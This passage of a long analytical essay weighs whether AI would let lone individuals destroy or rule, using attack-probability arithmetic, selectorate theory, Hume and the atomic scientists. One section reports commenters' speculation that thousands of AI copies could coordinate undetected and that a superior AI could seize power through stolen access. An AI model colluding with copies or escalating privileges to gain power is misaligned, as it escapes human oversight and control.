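Very few people want to commit mass murder, so the argument depends on what happens when a tiny chance applies to a huge number of people. Suppose that N people are able to carry out an attack, and that each has a probability p of doing so in any year. One person refrains with probability 1 − p, so all N refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives:

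Chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses a p of one in a million, which is only an illustration.

| People able to attack (N) | Average attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% | almost 100% |

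Bostrom notes that it would not be very alarming if one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, as long as only a handful had the ability. For the nine nuclear-armed states, the formula gives a yearly chance of an attack of about 0.0009 per cent. If ten million people had the ability and the same tendency, an attack would be almost certain.

If Amodei is right about motive, p may rise along with N, which would make the increase steeper. Suppose that only 1,000 experts are able to attack and that each has a one in 100 million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 0.001 per cent. If AI extends the ability to a million members of the public, each with a one in a million chance, the yearly chance rises to about 63 per cent. That is more than a 60,000-fold increase, from only a thousandfold increase in the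 number of able people and a hundredfold increase in each person's chance of attacking.

The physician John Sotos applied similar reasoning to whole civilisations in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). His model has two parameters, one for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is and one for its psychology and society. Even with optimistic values for the second, the model gave humanity a median survival time of decades to centuries. After 80 times the median, only one civilisation in 10^24 would survive, which Sotos offers as a possible reason why nobody has found aliens. That figure comes from halving the number of civilisations 80 times, so it assumes that the danger stays the same for thousands of years and that the survivors learn nothing that makes them safer.

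The simple formula has a similar weakness, since a government that survived one attack would try hard to prevent the next. The formula also treats every attempt as a success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates risk by multiplying the number of attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm a successful attack does. The chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage, because the attacker has to get through all of them.

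An attack might, for example, have two stages that mainly require information, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, and two that require practical work, each with a 5 per cent chance. One attempt in 40,000 would succeed. If AI raised the chance at both information stages to 90 per cent, about one attempt in 500 would succeed, 81 times as many as before, though almost every attacker would still fail. If a million able people together made one attempt a year, an attack would then succeed about once in 500 years on average. If there were ten million, together making ten attempts a year, one would succeed about once in 50 years.

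AI may also affect the number of attempts and the harm they do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates these effects separately, and expresses more confidence that AI will raise the success rate than that it will make attempts more frequent or more severe.

Another assumption is that people decide independently, but attackers copy one another, and Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind the idea would occur to people everywhere. Suppose the average stays at one attack a year, but attacks come in bursts of five, about once every five years. The chance of at least one attack in a given year then falls from 63 to 18 per cent, but a country that could recover from one attack might not recover from five in the same year. If imitators add to the attacks that would have happened anyway, the average also rises.

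The least certain quantity is p. If p is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion, the chance that at least one of ten million able people attacks in a year is about 50 per cent. If p is known to be one in a million, the chance is over 99.99 per cent. Being almost certain of an attack therefore requires being almost certain that p is high enough, and nobody has measured how often people would use a weapon they have never had. A more reliable conclusion is that if the number of able people grows a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the average number of attacks also grows a thousandfold, whatever p is.

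### Destruction and blackmail

Threatening a country can mean endangering it or demanding something from it. Someone who only wants to destroy does not need to communicate with anyone, but a blackmailer has to convince the government that the weapon exists, that they will use it if the government refuses, and that they will not use it if the government gives in. The blackmailer must also deliver the demand without getting caught, and keep control of the weapon and stay calm while waiting for an answer.

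Kaczynski tried something like this. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published his long manifesto under duress, hoping to end his bombings. Joy quotes the computer scientist David Gelernter, whom one of the bombs had gravely injured, on the newspapers' dilemma. Kaczynski might have been lying about stopping, but publication might save lives, and a reader might guess who the author was. Kaczynski had avoided capture for years until his brother read the manifesto and recognised him.

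His earlier bombs had proved that he could carry out his threats. A blackmailer with a contagious disease might find this harder to prove, because releasing the disease as a demonstration would begin the catastrophe, and nobody could undo the release once the government agreed to pay. The threat is also harder to believe if the disease might kill the person making it. Joy expected that some future weapons would affect only a certain area or a genetically distinct group. Such weapons would suit a blackmailer better because their owner could use them and survive.

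Blackmail also becomes less effective as more people acquire the weapon. A government might reasonably give in to one blackmailer, but if a million people could make the same threat, giving in to one would not protect it from the others and would encourage them to make their own demands. A technology as widely available as "easy nukes" could therefore make destruction very likely while giving each owner little bargaining power. Bostrom includes extortionists among the people who would destroy cities in his scenario, presumably because some of their threats would fail.

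Successful blackmail also requires social skill. The blackmailer has to judge what officials will believe, bargain with them, and seem both ruthless enough to kill and reliable enough to keep a promise. An AI model might suggest tactics and draft the messages, but the officials would still have to trust the person who sent them.

### Spartacus with a tank

A common objection to stories about lone attackers is that they give one person future weapons but assume everyone else still has today's technology. *Consequences of increased ability to kill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that any individual may eventually have the power to kill millions. One of its examples is a person who can move asteroids and could steer one into the Earth. A commenter replied that this was like saying Spartacus, who led a slave revolt against Rome, could have conquered the city if he had used a tank. If one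 person can push an asteroid towards the Earth, another person, a company or a government can push it away.

This is a good answer to the idea that a lone genius could conquer a country, but a weaker one to the idea that someone could destroy a country, since the tool that does the damage may be useless for preventing it. Everyone in Bostrom's imaginary city could own a battery and some glass without anyone being safer. Another comment in the discussion made the same point about real nuclear weapons, whose invention brought no protection against them.

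States have relied instead on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a punishment the attacker wants to avoid. But another commenter pointed out that deterrence does not work on someone who wants as many people as possible to die and does not care about surviving. It also requires knowing whom to punish, and a lone attacker may be much harder to identify than a state. The objection therefore holds only where the offence-defence balance favours the defenders.

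One of the commenters also argued that fear of individual power was misplaced, because Genghis Khan had killed more people than Hitler. The conservative estimate given in the discussion was 40 million deaths. Organisations have indeed carried out the largest massacres, some of them with simple weapons. But those massacres are weak evidence of what one person could do with a contagious germ, which no medieval army could have engineered.

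### What institutions can change

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had written together about the social side of information technology, thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accused technological prophets of "tunnel vision", meaning projecting a technology forward as if nothing else would happen. In 1940, for example, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat people's houses and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power their cars. He overlooked the practical problems, the costs and the politics.

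Brown and Duguid argued that technology and society shape each other. For example, genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protesters, regulators and consumers held them back. They also pointed out that scientists work in networks where rivals and colleagues constantly watch one another. This makes it harder to release something dangerous unnoticed, and it spreads the knowledge needed to respond. They thought people like Kaczynski, who cut themselves off from these networks, could be a significant threat, but hardly to society as a whole.

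Part of their case is now out of date. They reassured readers that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language ability or common sense of a five-year-old. Their argument about institutions does not depend on that claim, and the history of dynamite gives the argument some support. Hammes reports that regulation helped reduce bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which did not regulate dynamite effectively, bombings continued until the country dealt with their social causes.

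Institutions have most influence over people who need something from them, such as a job, a permit or a supply of explosives. Joy worried about technologies that would let people work without laboratories. When a model answers questions that a student would once have asked a supervisor, there may be no supervisor to notice that the questions are strange. The company that runs the model could do some of this monitoring, but only if the attacker uses a model that a company controls.

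Institutions also tend to improve after failures. Public resistance to genetically modified crops grew over several years, which gave companies and governments time to adjust. A society might not have the chance to adjust after the kind of attack Joy feared. Brown and Duguid hoped that warnings like Joy's would prompt people to build new institutions before such an attack, and so prove him wrong. If they were right, decades without a disaster would not show that the warnings had been unnecessary.

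### Whether violent people would bother

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely heard, is that violent people may not want to use a model to carry out a biological attack, even if it could help them in principle. Many lone killers are disturbed and impulsive, and most lack the patience for a project lasting months. A biological attack could also infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular people and does not resemble the military-style fantasies that attract many violent people. If the objection is right, the millions of people whom AI makes able to attack would have a much lower p than the general rate of violence suggests.

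The behaviour of terrorist groups gives the objection some support. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds limited evidence that generative AI has fundamentally changed terrorism, although it can make some terrorist activities more efficient. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke studied how the Islamic State and its supporters use AI. In June 2025, a magazine published by the group's Afghan branch told readers that using AI was a personal religious duty, then withdrew the statement. The magazine's advice showed little understanding of the technology, and one suggestion was to ask a chatbot for halal business ideas. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but makes the more likely ones only moderately worse.

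The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper, he wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. It is fair to ask for such data from anyone who claims that the trend already exists. But past figures cannot rule out a sudden change, because a rare catastrophe does not appear in them until it first happens.

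Amodei calls the lack of interest in biological attacks "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and the motive to attack only has to arise once. Selective biological weapons could also attract people who would never want to kill at random. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes terrorists as poor pioneers but often capable adopters, and notes that the attackers of 11 September 2001 combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attacks, in a new way. Amodei does not expect biological attacks as soon as many people become able to carry them out, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

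The arithmetic partly supports him. If impatience and lack of interest cut p from one in a million to one in 100 million, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance each year that at least one of ten million able people would attempt an attack, though most attempts might fail. Patience may also matter less in future, because the AI that Amodei expects could work for weeks on its own. That would spare an attacker much of the tedious computer work, though not necessarily the laboratory work.

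Amodei's example of patient attackers, the September 11 hijackers, gives less support to the claim that one person could threaten a country. There were nineteen of them, and al-Qaeda gave them money, training and direction. People willing to spend months or years preparing an attack often belong to organisations that keep them committed. His reply is therefore more convincing about small, disciplined groups than about loners, and even a small group needs someone who can recruit its members and stop them from betraying one another.

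## The argument that power still depends on other people's cooperation

Many philosophers and political scientists think better technology will not make social skill much less valuable, because nobody can rule without helpers who choose to obey. A government needs the loyalty of far more people than a band of attackers does.

### Hume's guards

In *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary* (1742), the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising how easily a few people govern many. He thought the governed are always stronger because there are more of them, so rulers have nothing to rely on but opinion. This applied to tyrants too. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

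Hume used "opinion" to cover beliefs about interests and rights as well as approval. People obey a government partly because they think it benefits them about as much as any alternative they could easily get. They also believe that certain people have a right to rule, usually because those people or their predecessors have ruled for a long time, and that people have a right to their property.

Hume answered the objection that guards obey out of fear or for pay by arguing that these motives can strengthen a ruler's authority but cannot create it. One man's bodily force "can reach but a small way", so people fear a tyrant only if they expect others to carry out his orders. Likewise, a soldier expects a ruler to pay him only if he thinks the ruler will control the treasury.

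Hume added that a ruler's power can rest on what people presume others think. Every guard might privately hate the emperor and still obey, because each expects the rest to obey. A ruler can therefore survive with little affection, but may fall within hours once his guards discover that the others hate him too.

### The price of loyalty

Hume did not say how many supporters a ruler needs or what the ruler must give them to keep their loyalty. Selectorate theory, which four American political scientists developed, offers an answer. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone who has a chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and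 the pope. In the Soviet Union it was almost every adult, though each had only a tiny chance of becoming an essential supporter. Saddam Hussein's winning coalition in Iraq consisted of the Republican Guard and his own clan.

A ruler survives by making members of his coalition better off than they would expect to be under a rival. This can be cheap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year and needs 100 supporters, chosen from a selectorate of 10,000. A rival promises to divide the whole $100 million among his own 100 supporters, so anyone who defects to him gets $1 million in the first year for helping. After that, the rival chooses his supporters afresh each year, and the defector has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen.

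Over ten years, defecting is worth $1 million plus nine times $10,000 on average, or $1.09 million. The ruler can match this by paying each supporter $109,000 a year. If R is the yearly revenue, W the size of the winning coalition and S the size of the selectorate, then:

Yearly pay needed per supporter = (R / W) × (1 + 9W/S) / 10

| Type of government | Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Yearly pay per supporter | What the ruler keeps each year |
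|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with rigged elections | 100 | 10,000 | $109,000 | $89.1 million |
| Military junta | 100 | 200 | $550,000 | $45 million |
| Democracy | 5,000 | 10,000 | $11,000 | $45 million |

The autocrat can spend little on supporters because they are easy to replace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the result a norm of loyalty, in which people stay with a leader because leaving is too risky.

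The size of the coalition also affects what the ruler buys. Suppose that $30 million spent on roads and clinics would be worth $11,000 a year to everyone in the country. The democratic leader could build them instead of paying supporters $55 million in cash, and would save $25 million. The autocrat would save only $1.1 million in payments to his 100 supporters, so he would lose money by building them.

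King Leopold II governed under both kinds of incentive at once. In Belgium he depended on an elected government, and he supported public works, the right to strike and laws protecting women and children. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he depended on a private army, the Force Publique. He used forced labour to extract ivory and rubber, and as many as 10 million people may have died.

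The theory also implies that a challenger whom people trust is far more dangerous to a ruler than an equally rich one whom they don't. In the Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), a talk by two of the theory's creators, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita explained that a rival can offer supporters a fortune now but cannot credibly promise any of them a place later. If the autocrat's supporters in the example were certain that the rival would keep them, the ruler would have to pay them $1 million each and would have nothing left.

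Rulers benefit from trust too. Over time they learn which supporters are attached to them and drop the others. Those who remain become more confident of keeping their places in the coalition, so they accept less in return for their support. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that leaders provide fewer benefits in total the longer they are in power, although the size of the coalition makes a bigger difference. The social skills that matter here are mainly bargaining, judging who is loyal and making believable promises, and they have little to do with charm.

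Technical skill can also let a supporter demand more from a ruler. If only three people know how to run a country's power grid, the ruler cannot replace them as easily as a guard whose job thousands of people could do. But their advantage lasts only as long as the ruler needs them and cannot train anyone else.

### How good the evidence is

Leaders' careers broadly fit the theory. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that nearly half of democratic leaders lost office within about a year, compared with about a third of autocrats. A quarter of autocrats lasted more than eight years, but almost no democrats did. Among leaders with small coalitions, those who presided over large black markets had a 10 per cent chance of lasting at least 19 years, while those who delivered peace and rapid growth had the same chance of lasting at least 13.5 years. The pattern was reversed among leaders with large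 coalitions, who had a 10 per cent chance of lasting at least 8 years with large black markets and at least 12.5 years with peace and growth.

The statistical evidence is disputed, however. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2006) pointed out that the usual measure of coalition size comes from the same data as standard scores for democracy, so the two are hard to tell apart. The theory's creators had used a method in their book that credited coalition size with everything it shared with democracy. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, most of the main findings disappeared. For example, larger coalitions had seemed to go with higher government spending, but in the new analysis they went with lower spending. The theory's creators responded in 2008 with new tests that they thought supported it.

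According to *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a more basic problem is that many autocracies have no formal rules for choosing a leader, or have rules that nobody follows, so it is hard to say who belongs to the selectorate or the winning coalition. The article concludes that the theory is a "blunt instrument" for understanding such governments.

These criticisms weaken the theory's predictions about policy more than they weaken the claim that rulers need supporters. Still, if researchers cannot identify a winning coalition in advance, they can explain any coup afterwards by saying that the ruler lost the coalition's support.

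The Congo also shows how few supporters a ruler may need. At its peak, the Force Publique had fewer than 20,000 employees and 400 European officers, in a country of tens of millions. Leopold exported almost nothing to the Congo except weapons for this force. He still relied on other people, but guns let him rule with the cooperation of perhaps one person in a thousand. AI might reduce that number much further, which is why some people worry about AI-enabled coups.

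### Patel on intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) used a similar view of power to question common ideas about AI. He describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had more or less defined power.

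If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. Patel points out that physicists do not run the world, and he suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this skill than with height.

Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea about power, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. In real life, he argues, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him a lot of authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. This authority is different from social skill. Trump needed social skill to win elections, but most officials would carry out the lawful orders of any president, even one without charm.

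Patel also argues that intelligence does more for societies than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. Patel attributes this to spillovers, because people in smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

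The correlation between countries' wealth and their test scores is weak evidence for this, because rich countries can afford the schooling and nutrition that raise scores. Trevithick is a better example. His knowledge was worth a fortune, but other people had the capital and organisations to profit from it.

The absence of physicists among world leaders is also weak evidence. A reader of Patel's blog asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and pointed out that power also depends on charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks. If people need several qualities to reach the top, those who get there will seldom be the best at any one of them, even if each quality helps a great deal. Few physicists run for office, too. And people who expect technology to favour knowledge are predicting a change, which a description of today's leaders cannot rule out.

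### Whether AI copies could cooperate instead

Someone reposted Patel's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter replied that AI may not face the same limits as people. People have to work together to achieve anything complex because they have different abilities. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics, and a successful politician may have no idea what physics makes possible. An AI could in principle combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Its owner or developer could also run thousands of almost identical copies, which might pursue the same goals in ways that humans could not prevent or perhaps even detect. A commenter on Patel's own blog added that AIs can share memories and communicate with one another more easily than with people.

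Both commenters can agree with Patel that power comes from many minds working together, but they differ from him over whether those minds have to be human. If the minds don't have to be human, someone could have the benefits of a large organisation without persuading anyone to join it.

But thousands of cooperating copies would not have a government's authority. Courts would not enforce their rulings, and soldiers would have no reason to obey them. The copies would have to persuade, pay or deceive people, or find a way to do without them.

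*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, describes one technical way around the need for other people's cooperation. A billionaire is powerful because banks and companies respond to his signature or password, much as a lock responds to a key. A clever hacker can sometimes get the same response without permission. The essay expresses doubt that any individual has ever gained power drastically and rapidly through intelligence, but suggests that a sufficiently superior AI could.

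Stolen access works only while other people treat it as genuine, a weakness Hume would have recognised. A bank can freeze an account and reverse a payment, and an officer who doubts an order can call headquarters. A hacker would therefore find it hard to govern a country with stolen passwords, but might need only a few minutes of access to open a dam.

### The atomic scientists

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs are a test case for how much power knowledge gives people inside a large organisation. They understood the weapon better than the politicians did, and some tried to influence how it was used.

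In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whose work on uranium had helped make the atomic bomb possible, began trying to prevent a nuclear arms race. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, he was the first to see clearly that building the bomb without telling the Soviet Union would almost certainly lead to one. In a talk reproduced in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, said that Bohr wanted to consult the Soviet government while it was still an ally, and believed that nobody could control atomic energy without a very open world.

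Bohr had powerful friends. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British atomic project, liked him. *Bush's Memo of Conference* records that the Supreme Court judge Felix Frankfurter had insisted that President Roosevelt see Bohr. But Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill in May 1944 was "a disaster", according to the biographer Graham Farmelo. Bohr said afterwards that Churchill "scolded us like two schoolboys". He followed up with a letter, and later met Roosevelt, with no more success. That September the two leaders signed a secret agreement that rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal*, 1944).

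Oppenheimer remarked that even very wise men easily failed to understand Bohr, but experienced politicians did no better with Churchill, so Bohr's failure was not simply due to a lack of social skill. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, shows that Anderson, the ambassador Lord Halifax and Churchill's science adviser Lord Cherwell all had doubts about how the Allies were going to use the bomb. Churchill kept most of his own ministers and military chiefs in the dark. When Anderson asked him to inform more of them, he wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, had known nothing about the weapon. As prime minister, Churchill could decide who took part in the argument, and neither expertise nor tact was much use against that.

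In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made another attempt. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They predicted that an arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

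The scientists' forecast was excellent, but it had no effect on the decision. They wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" about policy, and military censors inked out some of their sentences. They wanted the government to treat the bomb as a question of long-range national policy. Vaynman (2005) considered that plea still unanswered sixty years later.

Scientists who knew how the bomb worked also disagreed about whether to drop it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how a panel of four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer, rejected the proposal for a demonstration and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

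Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, then organised a petition to President Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Seventy people signed the version of 17 July. Many others could not have signed, because the project's secrecy rules kept them from knowing they were working on a bomb. Army officers stopped the petition from circulating at the Oak Ridge site, and at Los Alamos Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence to use against Szilard. In a letter of 4 July, *Groves Seeks Evidence against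 Szilard* (Groves, 1945), he asked Cherwell, Szilard's former employer at Oxford, about a meeting between the two men.

Szilard had been much more influential in 1939, when he wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the American government to begin work on the bomb. The government needed people like him to build it. By July 1945 he was asking the government to hold back a weapon it already had. The project had tested a bomb the day before the petition's date, and the army could drop one without its designers' consent, which made the scientists dispensable in the terms of selectorate theory.

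This is strong evidence that experts do not automatically control what they make for an organisation. It is weaker evidence about experts who can work alone. Szilard could conceive of a nuclear chain reaction by himself, but turning the idea into a bomb required a huge industrial project. If he could have built one alone, Groves's control of the paperwork would not have mattered.

### China's engineers

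China looks like a counterexample, because engineers came to run the country. In 2002 the Chinese Communist Party chose nine members for its top body, the Politburo Standing Committee. Eight had trained as engineers and the ninth, Wen Jiabao, as a geologist. Hu Jintao, the new party leader, had studied hydraulic engineering and worked on a dam project.

But Hu rose through the party rather than through his skill as a dam engineer. He joined as a student, attracted the support of a senior official in Gansu province, led the party's youth league and then served as party chief in two regions. His colleagues had also spent decades rising through ministries, state companies and provincial governments, where their superiors decided whether to promote them.

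Engineering degrees did help people start political careers in China. In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping and his allies wanted younger and better-educated officials to modernise the economy. China's universities had trained large numbers of engineers, while subjects such as law and sociology had been politically dangerous, so many of the party's educated recruits were engineers. To rise further, they also needed patrons and political judgement.

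The later decline in the number of engineers supports this reading. Of the seven members of the committee that took office in 2012, only Xi Jinping and Yu Zhengsheng had trained as engineers. Most of the others had studied subjects such as economics, law or history. China's technology had become far more advanced over those ten years, so the share of engineers should have risen if complex technology automatically brought them to power. A committee of seven or nine people is a very small sample, though, and in 2022 the party promoted several former managers from the aerospace and weapons industries to the larger Politburo. The qualifications the party wants seem to change over time.

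Xi studied chemical engineering, but his career depended much more on other people's confidence in him. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why powerful individuals are dominating politics* describes how he built trust with senior officials by being predictable, which helped him survive local scandals that would have ended other careers. After he took power in 2012, he relied more on dominance and purged senior military officers. The same article calls China a country led by engineers rather than lawyers, which may help explain how quickly it builds railways but does not explain how those engineers became its leaders.

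### Why destruction is different

Both cases support Hume's view of the power to rule. To direct millions of people for years, a ruler needs at least a small group who will keep carrying out orders, and technical knowledge does not supply one. The group may obey for money, out of habit or because its members fear one another, so the ruler does not have to be likeable or just, but someone has to win the group's support and hold it together.

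Hume's argument does not extend to the power to destroy, because it assumes that one person acting alone can harm only a few others. That was true of a man with a sword or a musket, but someone who could make and release a contagious disease could harm many people. They would have good reason to fear that person even if nobody obeyed him.

Ruling also takes much longer than destroying. The autocrat in the example has to pay his 100 supporters every year, and he loses power as soon as they find a better offer. An attacker needs cooperation only until the attack, because helpers who change their minds afterwards cannot undo the damage. Franck and colleagues saw this problem in 1945, when they warned that nuclear warfare favoured the aggressor more heavily than any other kind, and that an enemy could hide bombs in every major American city and explode them all at once. They thought science could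 not promise an effective defence, so protection would have to come from political agreement between countries.

Cooperation can even be a handicap for an attacker, since any helper might talk. If each member of a plot independently has a 5 per cent chance of informing the police, a plot with twenty members has about a 36 per cent chance of staying secret, and one with five members has about a 77 per cent chance. A tool that replaces helpers mainly saves a ruler money and reduces the risk of a coup, but for an attacker it also removes the people most likely to give the plan away.

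## The argument that AI will make expertise cheap and social skill valuable

If Hume and Patel are right that power depends on cooperation, social skill should keep its value. Some writers expect it to become more valuable, because AI will do the reasoning that people now pay experts to do.

When something becomes abundant, its price falls, and whatever people still need alongside it becomes more valuable. A hospital that can get an excellent diagnosis from AI for a few pence still needs someone to persuade a frightened patient to have the operation. On this forecast, a person's own expertise would lose value because machines would do most technical work, although that work would matter as much as ever.

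### Rollert's charismocracy

John Paul Rollert, who teaches behavioural science at the University of Chicago's business school, puts the forecast plainly in Chicago Booth's *Your Grandkids Will Live in a Charismocracy*. For most of history, he writes, men distinguished themselves by physical strength. For nearly two centuries brains have mattered more, because companies, universities and government agencies needed engineers, accountants and analysts. He expects AI to do almost everything a brain can do, better and much faster. Spending years learning to write code would then seem as odd as refusing to use a washing machine.

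Rollert is looking about a hundred years ahead, as the economist John Maynard Keynes did in an essay on the lives of his generation's grandchildren. He thinks contests of intellect will survive as entertainment, much as people still watch runners although machines are faster. He expects most people to compete through wit, beauty and charm, because he cannot imagine technology entirely displacing "the struggle to be liked, admired, and influential". He points to a 2023 poll in which 57 per cent of Americans born between 1997 and 2012 said they would become influencers if they could. He calls this future a charismocracy and does not look forward to it.

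Rollert writes mainly about esteem, which is different from the power to rule. An influencer with ten million followers can sell them shoes but has no power to tax them. His best-known examples, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, also show that powerful people want admiration, but not that admiration makes people powerful. All three made fortunes from technology companies before they worked on their public image, and Musk and Zuckerberg control the social networks where they seek attention.

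The comparison with strong backs is also incomplete. Machines that could lift made thinking more valuable because they could not think. By the same logic, AI will make charm more valuable only if it cannot be charming itself, or if people insist on charm from a human. Voters might well insist on a human president, but that president could still use AI to write speeches.

The forecast also depends on how much human helpers add to a person's power, because widespread expertise makes social skill decisive only where they still add a great deal. The earlier formula, in which power equals kT + sH, shows why. Suppose AI raises everyone's knowledge (k) to 100 and everyone has tools of strength 1,000 (T). Knowledge and tools then give each person 100,000 units of power, and only social skill (s) can put one person ahead of another. If the help that social skill brings (H) is worth 100, someone with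 ten times the ordinary social skill is only about 1 per cent more powerful than anyone else. If it is worth 100,000, that person is five and a half times as powerful.

### Pay for social skill before AI

The American labour market had been shifting towards social skill, as in Rollert's argument, for decades before language models. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), Deming sorted occupations by whether they required more or less than the median amount of mathematics and of social skill. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of American jobs that required a lot of social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points. The share that required a lot of mathematics but little social skill, including many jobs in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Wages in these mathematical jobs rose by only about 6 per cent over the period, compared with about 26 per cent in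 jobs that required both skills.

Deming also compared two groups of Americans aged 25 to 33, one from the late 1980s and 1990s and the other from 2004 to 2012. He scored their social skill by how outgoing they said they were, and their cognitive skill by a written test. The table shows how much more people earned, and how much more likely they were to work full time, if they scored one standard deviation above average, which is higher than about 84 per cent of people.

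| One standard deviation more of | Outcome | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social skill | Hourly wage | +2.0% | +3.7% |
| Social skill | Chance of full-time work | +0.7 points | +3.0 points |
| Cognitive skill | Hourly wage | +20.3% | +15.1% |

The trend favoured social skill, but in the later group cognitive skill still raised wages about four times as much as social skill did. Being outgoing is a crude measure of the ability to win people's trust, so the true return to social skill could be higher.

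Deming's explanation is that social skill makes it easier for colleagues to trade tasks. Suppose Ann takes two hours to write a report and six to analyse the data for it, while Ben takes six hours to write and two to analyse. Each needs one report and one analysis, which takes eight hours alone. If Ann writes both reports and Ben does both analyses, each works for four hours, but they also have to agree on what they want and explain their work to each other. If this takes three hours each, cooperating saves each of them only one hour. If they get on well enough to do it in one hour, they each save three.

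On this account, social skill is valuable because people are good at different things, and AI could reduce those differences. If a model let Ann analyse the data in two hours and Ben write the report in two, each could do both jobs alone in four hours and would gain nothing by trading tasks. Something like this may explain the rise in solo papers that Matsui found. Making expertise easier to get could therefore lower the value of getting on with colleagues, which is the opposite of what Rollert expects.

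Social skill has also been a poor substitute for education. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, used the same surveys as Deming and found that the return to social skill rose mostly for college-educated workers, and much less for people with only a high-school education.

### AI and the price of expertise

AI can bring novices closer to the level of experts. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant that had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, suggested questions to ask and ways to explain the answers. It raised productivity by 15 per cent overall and by around 30 per cent among the less experienced and less skilled. Agents with two months' experience who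 used the assistant matched those who had worked for six months without it. The assistant passed on both technical knowledge and a good manner with customers, so it made some social skill more widely available as well.

The pay of educated workers gives more direct evidence that expertise is losing value. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses American earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed. Before ChatGPT's release, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 per cent higher pay in the most exposed occupations. After it, this return fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones. For a four-year degree, that would cut the pay advantage from about 35 to 32 per cent.

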